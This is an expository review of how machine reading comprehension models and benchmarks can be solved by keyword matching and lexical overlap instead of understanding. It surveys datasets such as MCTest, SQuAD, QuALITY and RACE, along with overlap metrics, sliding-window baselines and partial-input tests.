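# Keyword matching and lexical overlap as shortcuts in machine reading comprehension

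## What does it mean for a reading model to match words instead of understanding?

In machine reading comprehension (MRC), a system answers a question about a given passage, and researchers compare its answer with the one a person has marked as correct. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents the task as a test of how well a machine understands language.

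A model that matches keywords chooses an answer because it, or the text around it, repeats salient words of the question or passage. This can produce many correct answers without understanding. Early systems were openly designed to work this way. In *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) describe a 1999 program by Hirschman and colleagues that treated texts as bags of words, with a few linguistic rules added, and found the right sentence for 40% of its questions. Neural models learn their own rules from examples, so researchers can't simply look up whether they also match keywords. This concern has persisted through several generations of neural models. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), shared wording still influences how large language models represent text internally, even after training that improves their handling of meaning.

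### The task and its formats

MRC datasets differ mainly in the form of the answer. In a fill-in-the-blank task (cloze test), the system restores a word or name that has been removed from a text. In span extraction, the system marks the start and end of a continuous stretch of the passage as its answer. In multiple choice, the system picks from a list of candidate answers, or options, whose wording need not occur in the passage. Liu and colleagues add free answering, in which the system composes its own reply. This format is closest to real use and the hardest to grade.

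Four datasets recur in this literature. MCTest consists of 660 short children's stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a span of the paragraph. RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) has 97,687 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions meant to require facts from more than one paragraph.

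### How a model arrives at an answer

A neural model answers a multiple-choice question by scoring each option and converting the scores into probabilities. In the design that *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) treats as standard, the model reads the passage, the question and one option together, outputs a score, and repeats this for every option. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a widely used network for turning text into vectors, computes the score as the dot product of two vectors, one that the network produces from the whole input and one learned in training. *Beyond English-Only Reading Comprehension* (2019) applies this method to reading questions by adding each option to the end of the question.

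A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Two options with scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of −8 and −9 give the same probabilities, since only the difference matters. So 0.73 measures a preference among the available options and isn't evidence that the preferred option is good.

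Span extraction works similarly, except that the model scores the words of the passage instead of a set of options. The *BERT* model gives each word one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, and returns the span with the highest combined score. In both formats, training raises the probability of the correct answer but doesn't specify which features of the text the score should depend on, so a model can learn to rely on matching words.

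A generative language model, the kind behind chat assistants, has no such scoring layer. It predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. An evaluator can still score an option by placing it after the question and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write the score of option i as

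ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(token j of option i | context, earlier tokens of option i)

where the context is the passage and the question. Suppose an option has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their product is 0.04, and ℓ is its logarithm, about −3.2. A fourth token can only lower the total, however likely it is, so raw sums tend to favour short options. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing by the option's length. Another correction subtracts the log-probability the option has without any context, which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely whatever the question. A softmax over the scores again gives each option a probability.

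Qian and colleagues also separate two ways of putting the question. In the cloze formulation, the model scores the full text of each option without seeing the others. In the lettered formulation, the prompt lists all the options, and the model scores only the letters A, B, C and D. The two can disagree. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed a model of 1.7 billion parameters and measured how its accuracy changed on 2,000 two-way choices between a correct and a made-up answer. Accuracy rose 9.8 points under cloze scoring averaged over tokens, but fell 13.6 points under lettered scoring of the same items. They also cite earlier findings that the letter a model rates highest can differ from the answer it would write out. For closed commercial models, researchers may have only the written answer.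 *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) had to judge such models on generated text because their probabilities were not accessible. Any claim about which answer a model prefers therefore needs to state the scoring method.

### Counting shared words

To test whether a model matches words, researchers need a count of the matches. Lexical overlap is the share of words that two pieces of text have in common. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, define it for an option and a comparison text:

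overlap = (words of the option that also occur in the comparison text) / (words in the option)

The comparison text combines the passage and the question, but it helps to separate them because each pairing shows something different. Overlap between question and passage, measured as a share of the question's words, shows where the passage mentions the question's subject. Overlap between option and passage shows how much of a candidate answer's vocabulary comes from the passage. A system that relies on overlap between question and option need not read the passage at all.

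Here is a small invented case.

> Passage: Twelve children joined the club in spring. By autumn 30 had signed up, and the club hired a second coach.
>
> Question: Why did the club with 30 children need another coach?
>
> Option A: Because 30 children had to travel.
>
> Option B: Because it had grown.

Option B is correct. To see that, a reader has to understand that "30" means 30 children, compare it with the earlier twelve, and recognise the increase as the reason for hiring. The word "grown" is not in the passage. Content words are words with a meaning of their own, such as nouns, verbs, names and numbers, as opposed to "the" or "because". The question has five (club, 30, children, need, coach), option A has three (30, children, travel) and option B has one (grown).

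| Pairing | Shared content words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Question with passage | club, 30, children, coach | 4 of 5 |
| Option with passage | A: 30, children; B: none | A: 2 of 3; B: 0 of 1 |
| Question with option | A: 30, children; B: none | A: 2 of 3; B: 0 of 1 |

A rule that takes the option with the larger overlap picks A, whether it compares the options with the passage or with the question.

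Dropping function words can change the overlap score. If every word counts, option B matches the passage on "had", which has nothing to do with growth, and its overlap rises from zero to one in four. Such chance matches especially affect short options. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) drops function words when it compares a question with each sentence of a passage, and it reduces the question's words to their stems so that a different ending does not hide a match. The score also depends on the denominator. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) calculates question-passage overlap relative to the question's length, relative to the passage's length, and as the harmonic mean of the two. It reports a single-word overlap of 46% for the reading test OneStopQA and 53% for SQuAD. Such figures are comparable only if they count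 the same kinds of words and define the denominator the same way.

Dataset builders have also used overlap counts as a safeguard. For the larger part of MCTest, Richardson and colleagues treated an option as present in the story if at least half of its content words occurred there. If the correct option was present, at least two of the wrong options, or distractors, had to be present as well. This rule prevents a model from finding the answer by picking the only option whose words appear in the story. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of four-option questions on long articles, tested for the same weakness after the dataset was built. Choosing the option with the most overlap with the article gave 26.6% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, though simple matching scores well on some other datasets. Neither check measures overlap between the question and the options.

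### A fair cue and a shortcut

Matching words can be a sensible first step, because a question about a passage has to mention what it is about, and the answer often lies near those words. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe how a sensible reader would work out what causes precipitation to fall. The reader first matches the question to the part of the paragraph where precipitation "falls under gravity", and then works out that "under" indicates a cause. The researchers told their question writers to avoid the paragraph's wording and even disabled copying and pasting, yet the dataset still contains the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" alongside the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak."

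Matching words also helps a reader find the relevant sentence in the club example. The second sentence of the passage contains three of the question's five content words (30, club, coach), and the first contains two (children, club). A reader who counts shared words will therefore choose the second sentence, which is about the hiring. The mistake comes when the reader uses the same count to choose an answer option.

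Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the correct label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, because changing the name doesn't change the verdict. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, word overlap between them is often necessary but not sufficient. Even an ideal reader depends on such a feature, but the dependence becomes a fault when a model ignores the other features the answer requires.

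Their scheme applies fairly well to the club example. If "club" is changed to "school" and "coach" to "teacher" in the passage, the question no longer has an answer, so some link in wording or meaning between question and passage is necessary. It is not sufficient, because a sentence can repeat all of the question's words without explaining anything. Overlap between the question and the options is irrelevant here, like the director's name, because A is still wrong when reworded as "Because the players had to travel" and B is still right when reworded as "Because the club had grown to 30 children". On other questions, this overlap may be weak evidence that an option is at least on topic, so the judgment applies to a particular cue on a particular task, not to word matching in general.

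A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, similarly define it as a statistical correlation in the data that permits high performance without all the intended knowledge. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) adds that such correlations are useful in the training data but unreliable elsewhere, which is why they matter in practice. Word matching is usually a fair cue for finding the relevant sentence, but it becomes a shortcut when a model uses it in place of reading that sentence.

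A system that matches words can give the same answer as one that understands the passage. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) gives the example of a passage stating that Leo Strauss was a political philosopher, that "he was born in Germany", and that he wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. The question is where the book's author was born. A careful reader connects the book to Strauss and Strauss to "he", while a careless system looks for a place name close to the word "born". Both answer "Germany" and get full marks. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that a correct answer is only the first of three requirements for human-level competence. The system must also rely mainly on information that a competent reader would find relevant, and keep doing so when the texts change in ways that would not trouble such a reader.

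A little arithmetic shows how completely a single score can hide the difference. Shinoda and colleagues split a dataset by rule into shortcut examples, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and anti-shortcut examples, where it fails. The club question is an anti-shortcut example for question-option overlap. If s is the share of shortcut examples, then

accuracy = s × (accuracy on shortcut examples) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on anti-shortcut examples)

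Suppose word matching is enough to answer 80% of the examples in a test. A system that only matches words gets those examples right and the rest wrong, so it scores 80%. A system that reads the passage but misreads a fifth of the time, whatever the wording, also scores 80%. To distinguish the two systems, we have to score the two groups of examples separately. The first system scores 100% on the examples that matching solves and 0% on the rest, while the second scores 80% on both.

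Real models will mostly fall somewhere in between, where the split must be interpreted carefully. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the right answer while keeping a cue fixed always changes something else in the text. A model may then fail because of that other change rather than because it relied on the cue. The club question, for example, also requires comparing two numbers, so a model that picks option A may have matched words or may have been unable to work out that the club grew.

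## How many questions can word matching answer by itself?

A trained model's wrong answer about the club can have more than one cause, but a program that only counts words has no other way to choose an answer. Its score on a dataset therefore shows how well word matching alone can do, and researchers can measure it without training a neural model.

MCTest came with a word-matching program. It answered 60% of questions correctly on the larger part of the dataset and 68% on the smaller part, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

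### The sliding window

Richardson and colleagues built the program in two parts. The main part slides a window along the story, and it goes through these steps for each option:

1. Put the words of the question and the option into one set, listing each word once.
2. Give every word in the story a weight of log(1 + 1/c), where c is the number of times it occurs there. A word that occurs once weighs 0.69 and a word that occurs eight times weighs 0.12, so "the" counts for little.
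3. Lay a window over the start of the story, as many words long as the set. Add up the weights of the words in the window that belong to the set. Move the window along one word and add up again, until the end of the story.
4. Take the highest total as the option's score.

The program then picks the option with the highest score.

One MCTest story is about a turtle called James, and one of its questions is what he pulled off the shelves in the grocery store. The options are pudding, fries, food and splinters. The highest-scoring window for each option is the same twelve-word stretch about the store. Only "pudding" occurs in that stretch, so it scores 3.8 and the others score 3.1.

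Another question asks what James did after he ordered the fries. The correct answer, that he went home without paying, scores only 2.2. The program instead picks the option that he "made up his mind to be a better turtle", which scores 5.0. All nine of those words appear together in the story's last sentence, so the weight of each one counts toward the option's score. That sentence describes something that happened about a month later, but the program has no way to detect this.

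The second part of the program takes each content word of the question that occurs in the story and counts the steps to the nearest content word of the option, ignoring option words that are already in the question. It averages these distances, scales the average by the length of the story, and subtracts the result from the window score. An option with no words left to measure gets the maximum distance.

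This program doesn't favor option A in the club example. The question already puts "30" and "children" into the set, so each option adds only one word that the passage contains, "had". The options tie on both parts, and the program chooses at random. A cruder rule, which counts how many of an option's words occur in the passage, picks A. So "word matching" covers rules that give different answers to the same question, and a low score for one doesn't rule out a high score for another.

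### Better matching on MCTest

To make their questions resistant to such programs, Richardson and colleagues told the writers that at least two of the four questions on each story should require information from more than one sentence of the story. This seems to have helped in the smaller part of the dataset, MC160, where the program answered 76% of the single-sentence test questions and 58% of the others. In the larger part, MC500, it answered 57% and 56%. Even when a question draws on two sentences, its answer may appear in the story close to words from the question.

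Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015), in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, then took matching further. They added up the scores from every window size from 2 to 30 words, instead of using just one size, and included a count of matches over the whole story. They also reduced words to their stems. For some question types, such as "who" questions, they replaced pronouns and other references with the character's name. For questions like "What did James not eat for dinner?" they reversed the word scores, so that a match counted against an option. Replacing pronouns arguably goes beyond matching, since it requires working out who "he" is, but the final choice still depends on counting shared words.

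Two early neural systems help show how strong these scores were. Yin, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Machine Comprehension*, presented what they believed was the first deep-learning system for MCTest. *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data* (2016) followed soon after. The figures below are test accuracies from the dataset's official results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, except for the matching-only result of Smith and colleagues, which is from their paper.

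| Method | MC160 | MC500 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Sliding window | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Sliding window and distance | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| Smith and colleagues, matching only | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Smith and colleagues, with an entailment system | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Yin and colleagues, neural | 63.1% | 52.9% |
| *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model*, neural | 74.6% | 71.0% |

The baseline figures on the results page are slightly higher than those in the original paper, mainly because the page gives partial credit for ties instead of breaking them at random. It also gives the distance score more weight and corrects an error in the published formula.

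The network of Yin and colleagues scored below the plain sliding window on MC500. *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model* attributes the weak results of early neural systems to sparse and complex data, which is plausible given that MC500 has only 300 training stories. Its own network beat the best matching program by five points on MC500 but by only 0.3 points on MC160. People scored about 97%, far above every system in the table.

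Richardson and colleagues suggested that MC500 is harder for these programs because its questions are more difficult, noting that people also did slightly worse on it. Smith and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the rule that keeps the correct option from being the only one found in the story. The human scores fit Smith and colleagues' explanation better, since people scored less than one point lower on MC500 than on MC160, while the sliding window with distance scored eight points lower. Tuning may account for some of the gap, though, because Richardson and colleagues had developed their program on MC160 without looking at MC500.

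The stronger system's errors show where matching fails. Smith and colleagues got 66% of the MC500 test questions right after adding the entailment system, which estimates whether the story implies a statement. The figure was only 34% for questions with a negation, even with the reversed scores, and 48% for questions involving numbers. Many of the number questions require counting characters or objects, and the total may not appear in the story. These groups are small (29 and 43 questions), so the percentages are imprecise, but one would expect a program that ignores how words combine to do poorly on such questions.

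Accuracy alone is a poor guide when datasets differ in their number of options. Suppose a rule settles a share k of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. With accuracy a and chance level c,

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

On MC500 the sliding window with distance has an accuracy of 0.599 and a chance level of 0.25, so k is 0.47. On MC160 k is 0.57. *MCScript* (2018), a dataset of questions about everyday activities with two options each, reports 55.0% for a sliding window that compares word meanings instead of exact words. Guessing gives 50% on this dataset, so k is only 0.10, even though the accuracy is close to the MCTest scores. A plain overlap count scored slightly lower, at 54.4%, and people agreed with the marked answers 98.2% of the time. The formula is rough because a matching rule doesn't always guess at random when it fails. Word overlap can also favor a wrong option,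 as in the question about the fries. By this rough estimate, word matching answers about half of MCTest and perhaps a tenth of MCScript.

### Finding the sentence

Span extraction questions have no answer options to compare, so a matching rule would have to choose among all the spans in the passage. Researchers have therefore often measured whether matching finds the sentence that contains the answer, which is an easier task.

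*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* tested word matching on twelve datasets. For each question, it found the passage sentence that shares the most content words with the question and checked whether that sentence contained the answer. A second test checked which questions a trained neural model could answer from their first two words. For example, if the passage contains only one date, a question beginning "When did" can be answered without reading the rest of the question. Questions that neither test identified made up the hard part of each dataset.

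Here are the results for eight of the twelve. The scores are for neural models from 2017 and measure word overlap with the correct answer, except in the last three rows, which give accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Dataset | Sentences per passage | Answer in most similar sentence | Score, all questions | Score, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5 | 76.3% | 77.2 | 45.2 |
| NarrativeQA (plot summaries) | 28 | 52.6% | 43.7 | 39.6 |
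| NewsQA (news articles) | 30 | 46.3% | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 29 | 20.5% | 49.3 | 32.5 |
| QAngaroo (facts chained across articles) | 57 | 4.2% | 49.3 | 2.6 |
| MCTest | 18 | 33.5% | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| RACE | 18 | 23.2% | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| MCScript | 12 | 17.7% | 75.5 | 28.7 |

SQuAD has the highest share, but its passages are short. A random sentence out of five would contain the answer about a fifth of the time, so matching improves the chance roughly fourfold. In NewsQA, a random sentence would be right about 3% of the time, and matching raises that to 46%, about a fourteenfold gain. By this measure, word matching helps more in NewsQA than in SQuAD, the dataset best known for it.

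MCTest's 4.3% and MCScript's 28.7% on the hard part are far below the 25% and 50% expected from guessing, because the hard part contains only questions that the same model got wrong when it saw their first two words. A model that ignored the rest of the question would repeat its wrong answers and score zero. The MCTest model nearly did this, scoring 33.9% from two words and 34.3% from the whole question, so its collapse on the hard part mostly reflects how little it used the questions. On SQuAD the model scored only 25.0 from two words, against 77.2 from the full question, so its fall to 45.2 on the hard part is better evidence about the questions themselves, though the hard part contains only 15.7% of them.

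The researchers also read 30 questions from each part of each dataset, without knowing which part a question came from, and noted the least demanding skill that would answer it. In SQuAD, word matching was enough for 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones. In RACE, the figures were 17% and 7%. So the split separates easier from harder questions, but some easy questions still require knowledge or recognizing a paraphrase, including about two in five of the valid easy questions in SQuAD.

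A reader who has found the sentence still needs to pick the answer out of it. This matters for the next set of figures too. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, took 50 questions from each of six datasets and marked the sentences that contain the evidence for the answer. They then tried to predict these supporting sentences from five features:

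- the number of words the sentence shares with the question
- the length of the longest run of words they share
- whether a word from the question occurs in this sentence and no other
- whether a pair of adjacent words from the question does so
- the position of the sentence in the passage

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the sentence is a supporting one. Schlegel and colleagues trained it on all but one of the questions in a sample, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every question. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen sentences that are right) and recall (the share of right sentences that are chosen). F1 was 66% on DROP (a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic), 40% on MultiRC, 34% on ReCoRD, 26% on both HotpotQA and NewsQA, and 11% on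 MS MARCO.

HotpotQA's passages include extra documents that share many words with the question, which should make a classifier of this kind less accurate. The classifier still did better than random guessing, with a recall of 60%, though only a fifth of the sentences it chose were right. One HotpotQA question shows how word matching can still help. It asks for the population, as of 2010, of a city 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. A careful reader uses one passage to identify the city as Smyrna, Georgia, and another to look up its population. But "2010" occurs in only one sentence across all the passages, and that sentence gives the population, so a system can find the answer by searching for "2010" without identifying the city.

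Word overlap alone can't explain these scores, because sentence position is one of the five features. On DROP, where the classifier did best, finding the right sentence is furthest from answering the question, because 60% of the sampled answers were not stated in the passage and had to be worked out.

Schlegel and colleagues also looked for sentences in which a small word changes the meaning while most of the wording stays the same. For example, if a question asks for the longest touchdown, a sentence about a player who "almost scored" from 50 yards would mislead a system that only matches words. Apart from a few negations, they found no such sentences in the 300 questions they examined, which makes matching more reliable than it should be.

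### Words around the answer

Another rule looks at the immediate surroundings of the answer. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, take the five words on either side of it, drop the function words, and call the rest S. The words in S that also occur in the question form a second set, O. A question has an overlap shortcut if

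|O| ≥ 2 and |O| / |S| ≥ 0.65

where the bars stand for the number of words in a set. If seven content words surround the answer, at least five must come from the question. If there are only three, two are enough. The researchers chose these thresholds after labelling 40 examples by hand.

They applied the rule to bridge questions, which require the reader to identify one thing (such as the city near the air station) to find out another. It flagged 151 of 715 (21%) in a small version of HotpotQA and 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 2WikiMultiHopQA questions were generated from templates and a database of facts, which may explain why their wording seldom follows the text around the answer. However, Ho and colleagues found that the dataset's supporting facts are heavily concentrated in the first sentence of a paragraph, so a system could do well there by using position as a shortcut.

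The 21% also depends on what the rule counts. In the question about Smyrna, the five words before the population figure include "city" and "population", which are both in the question. The five words after it begin a new sentence and add four content words that are not in the question. Only two of the six content words match, well short of 0.65, so the rule doesn't flag the question. The word "2010" also points to the answer but is too far from it to count. So 21% is the share of questions with one fairly strict kind of overlap, and other questions in the same dataset may be answerable through other kinds.

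### Datasets that resist matching

*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, an eye-tracking study, reports less question-passage overlap in the multiple-choice test OneStopQA than in SQuAD. When only content words count, the overlap is 38% in OneStopQA and 49% in SQuAD, a wider gap than when all words count. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 12% and 20%. The comparison is fair because passages and questions are of similar length in the two datasets.

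OneStopQA also marks a critical span for each question, the text a reader needs to answer it. For content words, overlap with the question is 29% inside this span and 15% outside it. The study describes overlap as only slightly higher inside the span, which is accurate when all words are counted (34% inside and 28% outside). The span also averages only 32 of the paragraph's 109 words, so the question's content words are several times denser there. A reader who looked for them would often find the span, but the answer is usually not there word for word and has to be inferred.

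Matching does worst on *QuALITY*. Picking the option with the most overlap gets 26.6% accuracy, which by the formula above means that this rule settles about 2% of the questions. This is partly because of how the researchers collected the questions. They had writers read the whole article first, then tested the questions on people who had only 40 seconds with the text and could use a search function. Writers earned a bonus when most of these hurried readers got a question wrong and unhurried readers got it right, which rewards questions whose answers a keyword search won't find. Many of the questions ask for a reason, a description or an interpretation, and the options are long, averaging 11 tokens.

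This can't be the whole explanation. On half of the final questions, most of the hurried readers answered correctly, so a quick search or skim often worked. The overlap rule is also crude, because it only checks whether an option's words occur anywhere in an article of about 5,000 tokens. Most ordinary words will appear somewhere in a text that long, so right and wrong options get similar counts. Unlike the sliding window, the rule doesn't require the words to be close together, and it never uses the question.

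Matching words with the question, by contrast, remains useful in *QuALITY*. The researchers gave some of their models short excerpts instead of whole articles. The best model scored 55.4% with excerpts chosen by a trained search system, 53.8% with the sentences that shared the most words with the question, and 43.3% without any article. Word matching therefore provided most of the benefit of the excerpts, even though it is almost useless for choosing between the options in this dataset.

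### An available shortcut and a used one

All these figures describe texts and questions, so they don't go out of date as models improve. If a rule without any understanding gets 60% on MC500, the same score from any model is no evidence of understanding. But when a rule fails, like the one tried on *QuALITY*, that doesn't show the questions require understanding, because another rule might still succeed.

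Whether trained models use the shortcut is a separate question, and the evidence from these studies is mixed. Yin and colleagues' network scored below the sliding window on MC500, so it can't have been making full use of the available matches. The RACE model in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* did no better when the answer was in the most similar sentence (40.8%) than when it was elsewhere (43.3%). The SQuAD model did much better when the answer was in the most similar sentence, scoring 80.6 against 66.4.

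We would expect that last gap from a model that looks for shared words, but also from one that reads properly and makes more mistakes on harder questions, because the questions whose answers lie elsewhere may well be harder for any reader. Counting words in the dataset can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to add or remove matching words without changing the correct answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

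## Can the question and options give the answer away without the passage?

A reader who picks the option that repeats the question's words doesn't need the passage, so researchers can study this cue by taking the passage away. In a partial-input test, a model has to answer with the passage, the question or both removed. If it still beats guessing, it may be using question-option overlap, but it may also be using general knowledge, the length of the options or its memory of the test. Most partial-input studies measure all of these together, so we can learn little about overlap from their headline figures until we separate the causes.

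### An old problem for examiners

Writers of student exams also have to deal with this cue. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines*, tell writers to avoid "clang associations", options that repeat or resemble words in the question. NCCPA (2021), the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, gives a similar warning in a handout on clues for test-wise candidates. If a word occurs in the question and in only one option, candidates will suspect that option is correct.

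Writers can easily give the answer away by accident. They write the correct option while looking at the question, and they want nobody to be able to dispute it. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* gives this wish as the reason the correct option is so often the longest, and a longer option also has more room for words from the question. Writers tend to take less care over the distractors, and sometimes add implausible ones just to give every question the same number of options. In the club example, a hurried writer might have offered "Because the club had grown to 30 children" alongside "Because of the weather".

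A careful writer may reverse the cue. To remove it, NCCPA recommends putting the repeated word into more than one option. Haladyna and colleagues also recommend basing distractors on typical student errors, and one such error in a reading test is choosing an option because its words look familiar. Option A in the club example ("Because 30 children had to travel") is one such distractor. If enough questions are written this way, the correct option will usually have less overlap than the best distractor. A model could then do well by avoiding options that repeat the question's words, which would be just as much of a shortcut.

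Some evidence suggests that wording clues help students. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students averaged 71% on questions with a wording clue to the answer and 63% on questions without one. The gap was only about four points for questions whose correct option was the longest and for questions with implausible distractors. But these are comparisons between different questions, which may also differ in difficulty, and wording clues include more than repeated words.

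*Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* (Rodríguez-Díez, Alegre and colleagues, 2016) looks for such clues in the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. Five doctors checked 1,143 questions from 2009 to 2013 for 18 kinds of flaw, including a word or phrase that appears in both the question and the correct answer. The share of questions with any clue for test-wise candidates fell from 30% in 2009 to 20% in 2013. Repeated words are only one of these clues, so at most a fifth of the 2013 questions had this flaw.

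### Testing the overlap rule by itself

The most direct test is to have a program choose the option that shares the most wording with the question. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, did this for VCR, a set of four-option questions about images, by counting the sequences of one, two or three words that each option shares with the question. The correct option had the highest count on 66.3% of the questions and a distractor on 29.2%, with ties on the rest. The program gets about two in three questions right without seeing the image, compared with one in four by guessing. By the formula used above for MCTest, the rule settles about 55% of the questions.

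This is probably due in large part to how the distractors were made. A program took them from the correct answers to other questions, so they were written to fit those questions instead. Wang and colleagues also compared the options with the names of objects in the image. The correct option had the most matches on 42.8% of the questions and a distractor did on 40.2%, so the comparison gave almost no advantage.

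This is the clearest evidence that question-option overlap can be a powerful cue, but it comes from questions that are about images and use recycled distractors. The rule also adds up matches without dividing by the option's length. Longer options have more chances to match, so length may explain some of the 66%.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, applied the same rule to six sets of questions about videos and got much weaker results. They also tried four other rules, which pick the longest option, the shortest, the one least like the others and the one most like them. For each dataset, they report the best of the five scores. They also gave the questions and options to a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with and without the video.

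| Dataset | Guessing | Best of five rules | Model without video | Model with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

The overlap rule can't have scored higher than the best of the five rules, so it beats guessing by at most 2.9 to 9.7 points, depending on the dataset. On NExT-QA, the model without video beats guessing by 20.3 points, while the best rule beats guessing by 3.0. On EgoSchema, the figures are 27.6 and 9.7. Word overlap therefore can't explain most of the model's gain over guessing on these two datasets, unless the model uses shared wording in ways that a plain count misses.

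A clear example of the cue is an EgoSchema question that asks what techniques a person used "to work with the clay and clay mould". The correct option mentions a clay mould, while the distractors mention a hoe, skilful hands, a wheel and a kiln. Under the rule, the correct option shares seven sequences with the question, and no distractor shares more than five.

Another question asks for two materials that someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell. Only the correct option names two, a paint brush and a piece of wood, so a reader can find it by counting materials. The overlap rule also picks this option, which has 16 matches, over one that mentions a spoon and has 15, but the extra match is just the word "and". So when the overlap rule picks the right answer, it doesn't always mean overlap was the useful cue.

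In another run, Piercy and colleagues hid both the question and the options, and accuracy fell to about chance. The model could only guess a letter, so this run doesn't show how much the question contributes.

In a recent set of real exams, by contrast, the longest option was correct more often than chance. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, studied 839 four-option questions from the January 2026 Spanish specialty exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They described each option by 11 surface features, including its length, its position, words such as "always", and its overlap with the question. A logistic regression then predicted the answers to each exam after training on the other three. It got 34.4% right overall, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking the longest option every time got 34.6%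 right.

The weight for overlap was negative (−0.34), so of two options that are alike in the other ten features, the one with more of the question's words is less likely to be correct. We would expect this if the writers had put those words into distractors, as the advice to examiners suggests, but we can't infer their reasons, or how well a rule of avoiding overlap would do, from the weight alone. Overlap seems to add little or nothing to length, since length alone matches the score of all 11 features.

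García-Hidalgo and colleagues also tested 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models on these questions. Average accuracy was 93.2% on questions where the surface features had picked the correct answer and 91.7% on the rest. Once they adjusted for how hard the questions were for human candidates, the relationship became slightly negative and was compatible with no effect. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, which a cue that helps on so few of them can't explain.

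### Taking the passage away from a reading model

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran partial-input tests on several reading datasets. They replaced the withheld part with uninformative text so that the same networks could still run. To test the passage alone, they assigned questions at random. To test the question alone, they scattered the candidate answers through a passage of random words. They trained and tested networks on these corrupted versions.

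Three of the datasets are cloze tests. The Children's Book Test (CBT) removes a word from a sentence in a children's book and offers ten candidates, with the preceding 20 sentences as the passage. CNN removes a name from the summary of a news article, and Who-did-What removes a name from a news article's opening sentence. The chance levels for CNN and Who-did-What are estimates based on the average number of candidates. SQuAD has no fixed list of candidates to guess from, and its figures are F1 scores for word overlap with the correct answer.

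| Dataset | Guessing | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | 10% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CBT, common nouns | 10% | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN | about 4% | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | about 29% | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| SQuAD (F1) | – | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

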